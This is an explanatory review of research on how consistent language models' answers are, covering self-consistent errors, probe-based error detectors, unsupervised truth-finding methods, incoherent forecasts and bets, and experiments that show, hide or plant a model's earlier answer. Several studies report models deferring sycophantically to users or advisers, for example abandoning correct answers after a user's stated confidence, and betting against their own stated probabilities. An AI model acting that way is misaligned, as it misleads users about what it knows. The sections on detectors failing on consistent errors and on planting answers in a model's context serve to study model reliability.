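Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the main mathematics benchmark, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

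Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. One measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, tended to be higher for right answers when reasoning was off and for wrong answers when reasoning was on.

### Errors that never vary

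The extreme case is the self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues take the model's answer at temperature zero, draw 15 more at temperature 0.5, and call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and have the same meaning. They call any other wrong answer an inconsistent error.

Nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

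This finding is compatible with agreement being more trustworthy in larger models. Suppose a small model gives unanimous answers to 450 of 1,000 questions and a large model to 750, and each gets 50 of those wrong. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is 11% for the small model and 7% for the large one. But if the small model made 350 other errors and the large one only 100, self-consistent errors would rise from one in eight of all errors to one in three. Unanimity would be better evidence of a correct answer in the large model, but a check that looks for disagreement would miss a larger share of that model's mistakes.

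Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the science questions, and a score of 0.5 is again chance.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How probable the model found its own text | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
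| Semantic entropy | Agreement among ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | Activations of both models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. Their semantic entropy is at or near zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can hardly have a lower one. A probe is a small classifier, trained here on labeled right and wrong answers, that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe's score fell too, which is more informative because it suggests that these errors also resemble right answers inside the model, at least as far as such a classifier can detect.

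The improvement in the last row comes from showing the answer to another model, the verifier, and training a second probe on its activations. The method combines the two error scores:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{answering model}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

where λ is whatever weight works best on validation data. Part of the gain comes simply from using a more capable verifier. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the answers of a 7-billion one, the best λ was 1, which ignores the answering model altogether. But a small verifier from another family helped too. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.81 by itself, slightly below the answering model's own probe at 0.83, and the two together reached 0.85. A weaker source can add something if its errors have different causes.

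It is still unclear how much the causes of error differ between models. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. But Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options on GPQA more often than chance would explain. Asking a second model is therefore a better check than repeating the question to the first, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

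### Agreement between producing an answer and judging it

Many automated systems have a model review its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measures whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it writes something and when it evaluates the result. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer the question it wrote. In another, it lists examples of a concept and then judges whether they are examples. The study ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts. Because agreement by luck is likelier on some tests than on others, it adjusted the rates:

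$$C^{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

On a yes/no test, 90% agreement becomes 0.8.

The study then compared each model's self-consistency score with how often the model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the study adjusted for their scores on a medical exam. A rise of 0.1 in self-consistency went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (estimated coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036).

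This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The pattern appears only in comparisons between models, and the study included just ten. Within a single model, mistakes were not significantly more common on the concepts it applied more consistently (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The association also weakened substantially when one of the twelve tests was left out. That test measures whether a model will write an answer backed by incomplete reasoning and then endorse it, so a model inclined to approve whatever it reads could score well on it and also overlook missing medical warnings. The paper reports that the study could not fully separate this habit from self-consistency. The result still undermines the practice of choosing the most self-consistent model on the assumption that it will be the safest.

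The evaluations also aren't entirely fresh answers, because the model can see its own earlier output when it makes them.

### Searching for truth through logical consistency

A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use this requirement to find out what a model has learned, regardless of what it outputs. They hoped that few features inside a model other than truth would meet the requirement.

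Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It records the model's activations for each text and subtracts the average for all texts of the same kind, so that the word "Yes" or "No" doesn't itself separate them. Then it trains a probe p, which assigns each text a probability of being true, to minimize

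$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The probe is trained without an answer key. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term rewards it for putting one of the two probabilities close to zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with an answer key reached 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

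A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true has the same loss as a probe that labels them all correctly, so the loss can't show which labeling is right. Burns and colleagues suggested a way to tell in principle, but in their evaluation they tried both labelings and reported the more accurate one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The result resembles the old objection to coherentism that many different sets of beliefs can be equally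 coherent.

The theorem shows that such probes can exist but, as the paper acknowledges, not that training will find them. The paper therefore also reports experiments. In one, each prompt about a film review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes learned to detect the word, and accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. The result was similar with a more natural distraction, the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, also assigned at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review.

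Another finding casts doubt on how much logical consistency contributed to the original results. A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using negation, gave largely the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. Both methods seem to pick up the most prominent difference between the texts. In many ordinary datasets, that difference may be whether the answer is right, which would explain the original results. The researchers expect more elaborate consistency constraints to have the same weakness, because a model that can simulate other people's beliefs also has features for those beliefs, and the beliefs of someone who is consistent but wrong would pass the tests.

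### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method demands much more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels thousands of statements as true or false without an answer key. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i))-I(D)$$

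The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can predict each label y_i for statement x_i when it sees all the other labeled statements. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different solutions to one problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the method starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

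The results were much better than those of contrast-consistent search. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the same model after training on correct labels or, for the ranking of helpful answers, on ordinary human labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
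| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Ranking answers by helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

This is the best evidence for coherence as a guide to truth, but it came with a demonstration of when coherence fails. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could recover it from pairs of poems. It did no better than chance. The labels it finds can fit together perfectly and still express a different concept of a good poem. The method works only when the concept is salient, meaning that the model already represents it prominently.

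Mutual predictability, which depends on what the model learned in training, contributed more to the method's results than logical consistency did. Removing the count of contradictions made the results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task. But the method needed the count on the ranking task, because without it the method nearly always gave every item the same label.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation along these lines. It treats the trained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of answers are likely, and argues that searching for coherent labels selects a pattern that is simple by that estimate. The search uses no answer key, but the model's training data contained a great deal of information about the world. In Lewis's terms, the individual reports already had some credibility, and searching for coherence made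 better use of it rather than creating it.

The same dependence creates a risk on questions that people can't check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more salient to the model than truth and that humans may be unable to notice. A method that maximizes coherence could then produce consistent labels for the wrong feature, and only an outside check would reveal the error. People can also be consistent but wrong. In another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, human annotators guessed the gender of blog authors with perfect logical consistency but 60% accuracy, while the model's coherent labels led to about 80% accuracy.

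### Forecasts, updates and bets

Consistency checks are especially attractive for forecasts because they can reveal some errors before the outcome is known, when nobody can yet grade the forecast itself. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't, the two forecasts can't both be right. A bettor who sold a ticket on each outcome at the model's odds, for 60 cents each, would pay out one dollar on the winning one and keep 20 cents whatever happened.

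Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models revise their probabilities coherently. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, X, and asked for the probability p₁ that the patient had diabetes (D). Then they revealed the remaining measurements, E, and asked again. They also asked how probable E would be with and without diabetes, which by Bayes' theorem determines what the second probability should have been:

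$$p_2^*=\frac{P(E\mid D,X)\,p_1}{P(E\mid D,X)\,p_1+P(E\mid \text{not-}D,X)\,(1-p_1)}$$

The models' second probabilities were far from this value, typically by about 24 percentage points for the most coherent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it drew on more information. The models gave their second answer with the first still in context, so this experiment can't show how coherent their fresh answers would have been.

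In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet on the same questions at the market's odds. A model should bet on an event if it thinks the event is more likely than the market does. No model chose the side that matched its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and in many cases the GPT models chose the opposite side more than half the time.

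The market price is evidence, so seeing it can give a model reason to bet less, but not to change sides. A model that starts at 60% and moves toward a market price of 45% will still be above 45% unless it goes all the way. Lack of betting skill doesn't fully explain the mismatch either, because most of the models bet on the correct side of a simulated coin toss. The paper acknowledges that some of the mismatch may come from imperfect measures of what a model believes.

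A model's bets stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the betting goal, with a correlation of 85–90% between the directions of its bets in the two versions. To notice that the models were inconsistent, a user would have had to compare their bets with their forecasts.

Some kinds of coherence also predicted accuracy better than others. Models that updated more coherently were more accurate on the diabetes task, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Betting in line with stated probabilities was less closely related to forecasting performance, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.64 depending on the setup. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they don't support the idea that a single trait of consistency makes a model reliable.

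### What a contradiction proves

If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. This is true for any model on any topic, so contradictions can expose errors without an answer key. But the statements must really conflict. "The museum is open" and "The museum is closed" can both be true if the model said them on different days.

For repeated answers to a question with one right answer, the point can be put as a limit on accuracy. If C is the share of answers in the largest group and A is the share that are right, then

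$$0\le A\le C$$

If a model gives four different years for the opening of the Suez Canal in ten fresh conversations, and the most common year appears four times, at most 40% of its answers are right. Disagreement can therefore prove that a model is often wrong on a question, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong, and even the most common one may be. If all ten answers agree, they could all be right or all be wrong, so agreement can't prove that the model is right.

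Asking about related facts can expose more contradictions, but it can't reveal an error that all the answers share. Suppose the assistant always dates the canal's opening to 1867. It may also say, correctly, that workers completed the first American transcontinental railroad in May 1869, and conclude that the canal came first. These three statements are consistent, although the canal opened six months after the railroad. A contradiction would appear if the assistant also said that Empress Eugénie of France attended the opening in 1869, but not if it dated her visit to 1867 too.

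## Experiments that show or hide a model's earlier answer

To measure consistency pressure, researchers can ask a model the same question twice and control whether its first answer is in the context the second time. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed the best-known experiment of this kind. They described it in a July 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

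### The design

Most of the preprint's results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. One option was the true latitude and the other was 50% too high or too low. The model got about three quarters of these questions right.

It then received a second prompt, which repeated the question and added advice from another language model, along with that adviser's accuracy. The prompt invited the model to change its answer if it wanted to. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose both its answer and its accuracy. They varied three things:

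- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its own answer replaced by "xx", which made the advice neutral.
- The adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

This gives 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 versions of the second prompt, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every version. The researchers also measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" when it answered. They rescaled these probabilities to match the share of right answers on 40,000 other questions. They tracked the model's confidence in the option it chose first, even if it later switched.

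The baseline is the condition in which the model's earlier answer is hidden and the advice is neutral. It measures how often the model changes its answer merely because sampling is random or the second prompt is worded differently. If the model changes its answer less often when the earlier one is visible, the difference is the effect of seeing it.

### What happens when the model sees its own answer

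Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With neutral advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones.

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that of an ideal observer, which starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Neutral advice contains no information, so it doesn't change the ideal observer's confidence. After such advice, Gemma's confidence exceeded the ideal observer's by an average of 0.001 when its answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was visible. Gemma kept every visible answer after neutral advice, so it was no more accurate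 than it had been with its first answers.

This effect is called choice-supportive bias. Seeing its own earlier answer makes the model more confident in that answer and less likely to change it. This is also consistency pressure in the strict sense, because the earlier answer gave the model no new evidence about the latitude. It came from the same weights and the same question, with no source or written reasoning attached.

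### Copying, context and ownership

A simpler explanation is that Gemma copies the visible answer regardless of the question. To test this, the researchers gave it a task it always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. A model that only copied would keep wrong answers as often as right ones. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, but changed its own right answer in only 8.8%.

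Blind copying therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Gemma kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it otherwise performs perfectly. That figure averages over all kinds of advice, so the advice may explain some of it. The test also doesn't rule out that the model copies when it is unsure. It can tell from the prompt which number is even, but it has to recall a latitude from its weights, and on latitudes it kept every visible answer unless the adviser disagreed.

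Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes into the prompt, so that both the earlier answer and the facts were in the context. The bias remained. Models changed their answers in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. The preprint's main text reports that the bias did not differ significantly from that in the original experiment, but a figure caption reports that it was significantly lower.

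The effect did disappear when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, and that making an answer visible is not enough to produce it. This is their most important control, but it changed more than the label. The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt included no such statement about Gemma's own accuracy. Experiments test the role of ownership more directly when they attribute to a model a position it never chose.

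### Too much weight on opposing advice

The same model that clung to its visible answers also gave far too much weight to disagreement. Let c be the model's confidence in its first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the ideal observer's new confidence in the first answer is

$$c'=\frac{(1-r)c}{(1-r)c+r(1-c)}$$

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.7, confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.63 after opposing advice, and the model should keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer on average. In this example, a drop that large would leave its confidence at about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice changed its confidence only 1.1 times as much as it would change the ideal observer's.

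The figure of 2.58 is less precise than it looks, because a ratio becomes unstable when the ideal change is close to zero, as it is for an adviser who is right half the time. The points at which Gemma changed its mind are easier to interpret. An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not at much higher levels of confidence:

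| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The adviser in the first row is right 50% of the time on a two-option question, which is no better than chance. Gemma still usually followed its advice unless Gemma's own confidence was above 0.77.

Other models showed the same two tendencies to different degrees. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview answered a harder version of the latitude questions. The researchers had no access to o1-preview's probabilities, so they could measure only whether it changed its answer. In the last two columns, a positive score means more confidence than the ideal observer's and a negative score means less.

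| Model | Changes of mind under opposing advice (hidden / shown) | Confidence with neutral advice (hidden / shown) | Confidence under opposing advice (hidden / shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% / 39.2% | 0.001 / 0.210 | −0.300 / 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% / 39.2% | −0.079 / 0.144 | −0.338 / 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% / 83.8% | −0.154 / 0.136 | −0.312 / −0.250 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% / 36.2% | – | – |

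A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. The researchers took this as a sign that the model couldn't follow the advice and didn't analyze it further.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily moved

GPT-4o shows the combination most clearly. With neutral advice, it changed its earlier answer 0.7% of the time when that answer was visible and 35.2% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed the visible answer 83.8% of the time.

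There is no contradiction here if the two biases act on different things. Seeing its own answer adds to the model's confidence, and opposing advice takes too much away. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that seeing the answer multiplies those odds by 4, and that the model counts opposing advice as if two independent advisers had given it. Its confidence in the first answer would then be as follows:

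| Advice | Ideal observer | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Opposing, 70% accurate | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Opposing, 80% accurate | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the model that sees its answer exactly matches the ideal observer because its two errors cancel. Something similar may have happened with Gemma 3 27B, which scored only 0.007 under opposing advice with its answer visible, even though it was clearly overconfident without advice and underconfident with its answer hidden. A researcher who tested only that condition would have concluded that the model weighs evidence almost perfectly.

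The overweighting of opposing advice resembles sycophancy, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both may come from training models on human ratings of their answers, a common practice that can reward deference. But they didn't compare models trained with and without such ratings. They also argue that sycophancy can't be the full explanation, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement too, and sycophancy wouldn't make a model more confident in its earlier answer when that answer is visible.

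Models can also overreact to new data when there is no one to defer to. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models' beliefs as they searched for good combinations of experimental conditions. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of belief, because it would already have made that change. The models' beliefs moved too much in response to new data, and the study found no entrenchment. This is evidence against a general tendency to cling to earlier beliefs, although a language model inferred part of these beliefs from the written reasoning. The study also didn't compare hidden with visible answers, so it doesn't rule out an effect of seeing one's own answer.

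When a user disputes an answer, consistency pressure therefore makes the model more likely to keep it, while sycophancy makes the model more likely to abandon it. A model that keeps its answer may do so because it has good evidence or because the earlier answer is in its context. Counting only how often the model gives in measures the net effect of these influences, so a low sycophancy score may result from strong consistency pressure.

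### Evidence from newer models

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), the closest recent test of hiding an answer, found a much larger effect. Ni and Zou gave models factual statements to complete, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, and the model had to complete the statement again. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, adopted the wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the text "(answer submitted)" replaced it.

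This test used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so seeing the earlier answer made Qwen's final answers far more accurate by helping it resist a mistaken majority. The same pull toward its earlier answer would also lead it to keep a wrong answer when the majority was right.

Showing a model its earlier answer doesn't always provide this protection. Llama-3.1-8B adopted the wrong answer on 90% of questions even though its own answer was visible. The conversation format differed between the two models, which may explain part of the difference in results.

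Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They calculated, rather than measured, how often a model would be expected to repeat its verdict if its earlier one were hidden. For each of 240 short moral stories, they collected 21 separate verdicts from a model on whether the narrator's action was wrong. If the model said "acceptable" in 15 of the 21, it should say "acceptable" again about 71% of the time when it can't see its first verdict.

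The most informative cases are those in which the model's first verdict was the one it gives less often. On average across nine of the models, a fresh second verdict would reverse the first 79% of the time. With the first verdict and its reasoning in the context, the models reversed it only about 33% of the time, although nobody had defended it. Different wording may account for some of this gap, because the 79% is calculated from verdicts given in response to the original question, while the second request asked for a "final answer". Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same second prompt in both conditions.

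GPT-6 Astra was especially unlikely to change its answer. It changed 2 of 24,000 answers when the context contained its usual verdict. When the context contained its less usual verdict, it changed 1 of 1,100, even though many of these trials included a user's opinion on the story. It changed slightly more answers, 16 of another 1,100, when the user questioned or insulted them. Most trials included the model's earlier reasoning, which may have given it grounds for its verdict. The moral stories have no answer key, so the study couldn't check whether the verdicts it kept were right.

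Huang and Zhang also gave six models an arithmetic task with a correct answer. The models followed two counters through many rounds of a simple program and judged whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. On the longest problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers when asked again without any objection, although fresh answers would have differed from the original ones 27–41% of the time. The models may be partly justified in keeping their answers, because an earlier answer can include a worked calculation that would take many steps to repeat.

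On the same task, however, Sonnet 5 switched its answer 46 percentage points more often when a user claimed to be "fairly confident" of the opposite answer than without the claim. At least one much newer model therefore shows the same combination of stubbornness and oversensitivity as GPT-4o.

### Why changing an answer is not the same as openness to evidence

A model is open to evidence if it changes its answers more often for strong evidence than for weak evidence, and more often when its first answer is wrong than when it is right. Frequent changes alone don't show this openness. GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers when it had received no new information, because its answers vary.

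Gemma 3 12B had the first of these properties to some extent. It followed accurate advisers more often than inaccurate ones, and the difference was about the same whether its own answer was hidden or visible. Seeing its answer made the model less likely to change it overall.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the quality of evidence in a more realistic setting. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 claims about health science on a seven-point scale. Some claims were clearly false, some overstated a real effect, and others were reasonable but phrased too absolutely. The researchers then showed each model its earlier rating and a counterclaim that the model itself had written. They attributed the counterclaim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to one of four kinds of study, from a small pilot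 to a large randomized trial. If s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, the score for persuasion is

$$TE=\frac{d\,(s_1-s_0)}{a\cdot e}$$

where a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, from 1 to 4, and d is +1 or −1 so that movement toward the counterclaim counts as positive.

The models moved least on the clearly false claims, where Qi and Lerman describe all four as nearly immune. But the models differed greatly. On those claims, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.264 and Grok-3 averaged 0.169. Llama's average was higher than GPT-4o's or Qwen3.5-9B's on any of the three kinds of claim.

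A high score on this measure isn't a sign of openness either. A model that moves two points in response to a Reddit user's pilot study scores 2/(1 × 1) = 2, but one that moves two points in response to a randomized trial from the World Health Organization scores 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125. A model that responds only to strong evidence would therefore average a lower score than one that responds to everything. Qi and Lerman also found that when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source moved the models further. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a related problem when a person and another language model gave conflicting advice. If the prompt described the person as an expert, models that revised their answers tended to side with the person even when that advice was wrong.

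To find out whether changing its answers makes a model more accurate, researchers have to compare how often it gives up wrong answers with how often it gives up right ones. Huang and Zhang compared these rates for two Claude models on the arithmetic task and found opposite patterns. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. It often wrote out the calculation again when challenged, and most of those replies ended with the right answer.

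Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had correctly answered that a counter was below 93.5 after 54 rounds, although it had calculated 93 and the true value was 87. When the user expressed confidence in the opposite answer, Haiku said it would recalculate, showed almost no work, gave the value as 94 and switched to the wrong answer.

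## Experiments that attribute to a model a position it did not choose

A model may repeat its own answer because whatever produced it the first time produced it again. Researchers can rule this out by picking a position the model doesn't favor, writing it into the context as the model's own, and asking the question again. If the model now defends that position, prior knowledge can't explain why.

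A planted answer may still be some evidence, because "your previous answer was 6" reasonably suggests that some reasoning led to the 6. But an answer from the model's own weights should count for less than the same answer from a separate source of similar quality. A model that gives more weight to the answer when it is attributed to itself therefore shows consistency pressure.

### One position attributed to three sources

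Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other), and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave each position. They then attributed to the model one of the six positions other than its most probable one and asked again. They counted the model as having adopted the attributed position if it now gave that position more probability than its original top choice.

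The planted line attributed the position to the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often each model adopted the position.

| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
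| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

All eight models adopted a position more often when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another AI. Sycophancy alone can't explain this, because a purely sycophantic model would respond most to positions attributed to the user, and none of them did.

The models' original views still had some effect on their answers. For GPT-4o, the planted position gained about 12 percentage points less probability for each further step between it and the model's favorite position.

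Much of the effect depended on the word "your". The line read "Note that your previous answer was X", and Wang and Koch tested four models on 20 of the dilemmas with and without "Note that" and "your". Across the four models together, removing "your" lowered adoption significantly and removing only "Note that" did not, but the models differed. GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of cases with both, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised adoption to 36%, from 10% with neither. Neither wording had much effect on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

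GPT-4o needed both elements, which suggests another explanation. It may have read "Note that your previous answer was 6" as a hint that the user wanted a 6. If so, it was following an apparent instruction, and the claim that it had already answered 6 mattered less.

In a parallel experiment on wording, an instruction moved newer models much more than a claim about their past answers did. The five models that Wang and Koch class as newer adopted "remembered" positions in 12% to 42% of cases, compared with 80% to 100% for the three they class as older. When the line read "Consider position X when answering", the newer models adopted the position in 53% to 97% of cases. The comparison by age is rough, since DeepSeek-V3.2, in the older group, came out after Phi-4, in the newer one. Wang and Koch also acknowledge that they can't separate a model's age from its capability.

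### Whether an adopted position survives an objection

For each adopted position, Wang and Koch then gave the model an argument for its original favorite. The planted position kept its lead in 26% to 47% of cases in seven of the eight models and in 86% of cases in Qwen-2.5. By these figures, the argument dislodged most of the planted positions in those seven models, although the paper's discussion describes it as dislodging only a minority.

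Wang and Koch compare the surviving positions to human commitment and argue that a model defends the position because it committed to it a round earlier. Their design can't show this, because the counterargument came in a separate conversation that repeated the planted line but left out the model's acceptance of the position. The survival rates measure how often the planted line outweighs a counterargument, on dilemmas where the line had already led the model to adopt the position once.

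The argument also had an advantage because it pushed each model back toward its usual view. Huang and Zhang tested ten models, placing one of each model's own less usual verdicts in its context. When a user gave an opposing opinion, the rate of return to the usual verdict rose by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of the models, and the user's phrasing made little difference. A model may likewise abandon a planted position under a weak argument because it isn't its usual position.

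### Planted verdicts compared with fresh answers

Wang and Koch described the earlier answer in the prompt. Huang and Zhang, in their test protocol SycoLens, instead wrote the planted text into the model's own turn of the conversation. Nine of their eleven models received the full set of planted verdicts on the moral stories in three forms: alone, with a rationale of the model's usual length, and with a rationale twice as long. The models had written these rationales themselves when the researchers asked them to argue for a given side.

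The baseline is again the calculated rate at which a fresh answer would contradict the verdict, which Huang and Zhang call a memoryless redraw. Let q be this rate, and f the share of trials in which the model reverses the verdict when it can see it. The effect of the planted text is then

$$\text{share of reversals remaining}=\frac{f}{q}$$

A value of 1 means the planted text has no effect, and 0 means the model never reverses the planted verdict. The table covers verdicts on the side each model takes less often, for which q averaged 79%. The last row shows the earlier result for answers the models actually gave.

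| Text in the model's turn | Verdict reversed when asked again | Share of reversals remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 42% | 0.53 |
| Verdict with a rationale | 31% | 0.40 |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% | 0.37 |
| The model's own less usual answer | 33% | 0.42 |

No user had objected in these trials. A planted verdict without reasons cut reversals nearly in half. A planted rationale cut them further, though some of that may be ordinary persuasion, since a rationale contains arguments. On average, models stuck to a verdict about as firmly after a planted rationale as after an answer they had actually given, but this comparison varied widely between models.

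These figures come from the stories on which a model's fresh answers were split, 26 to 50 per model. Across all 240 stories, the models reversed planted verdicts 75% to 88% as often as newly drawn answers would have. Planting a verdict therefore works mainly when the model has no firm view, which is also when a user has the most reason to ask a second time.

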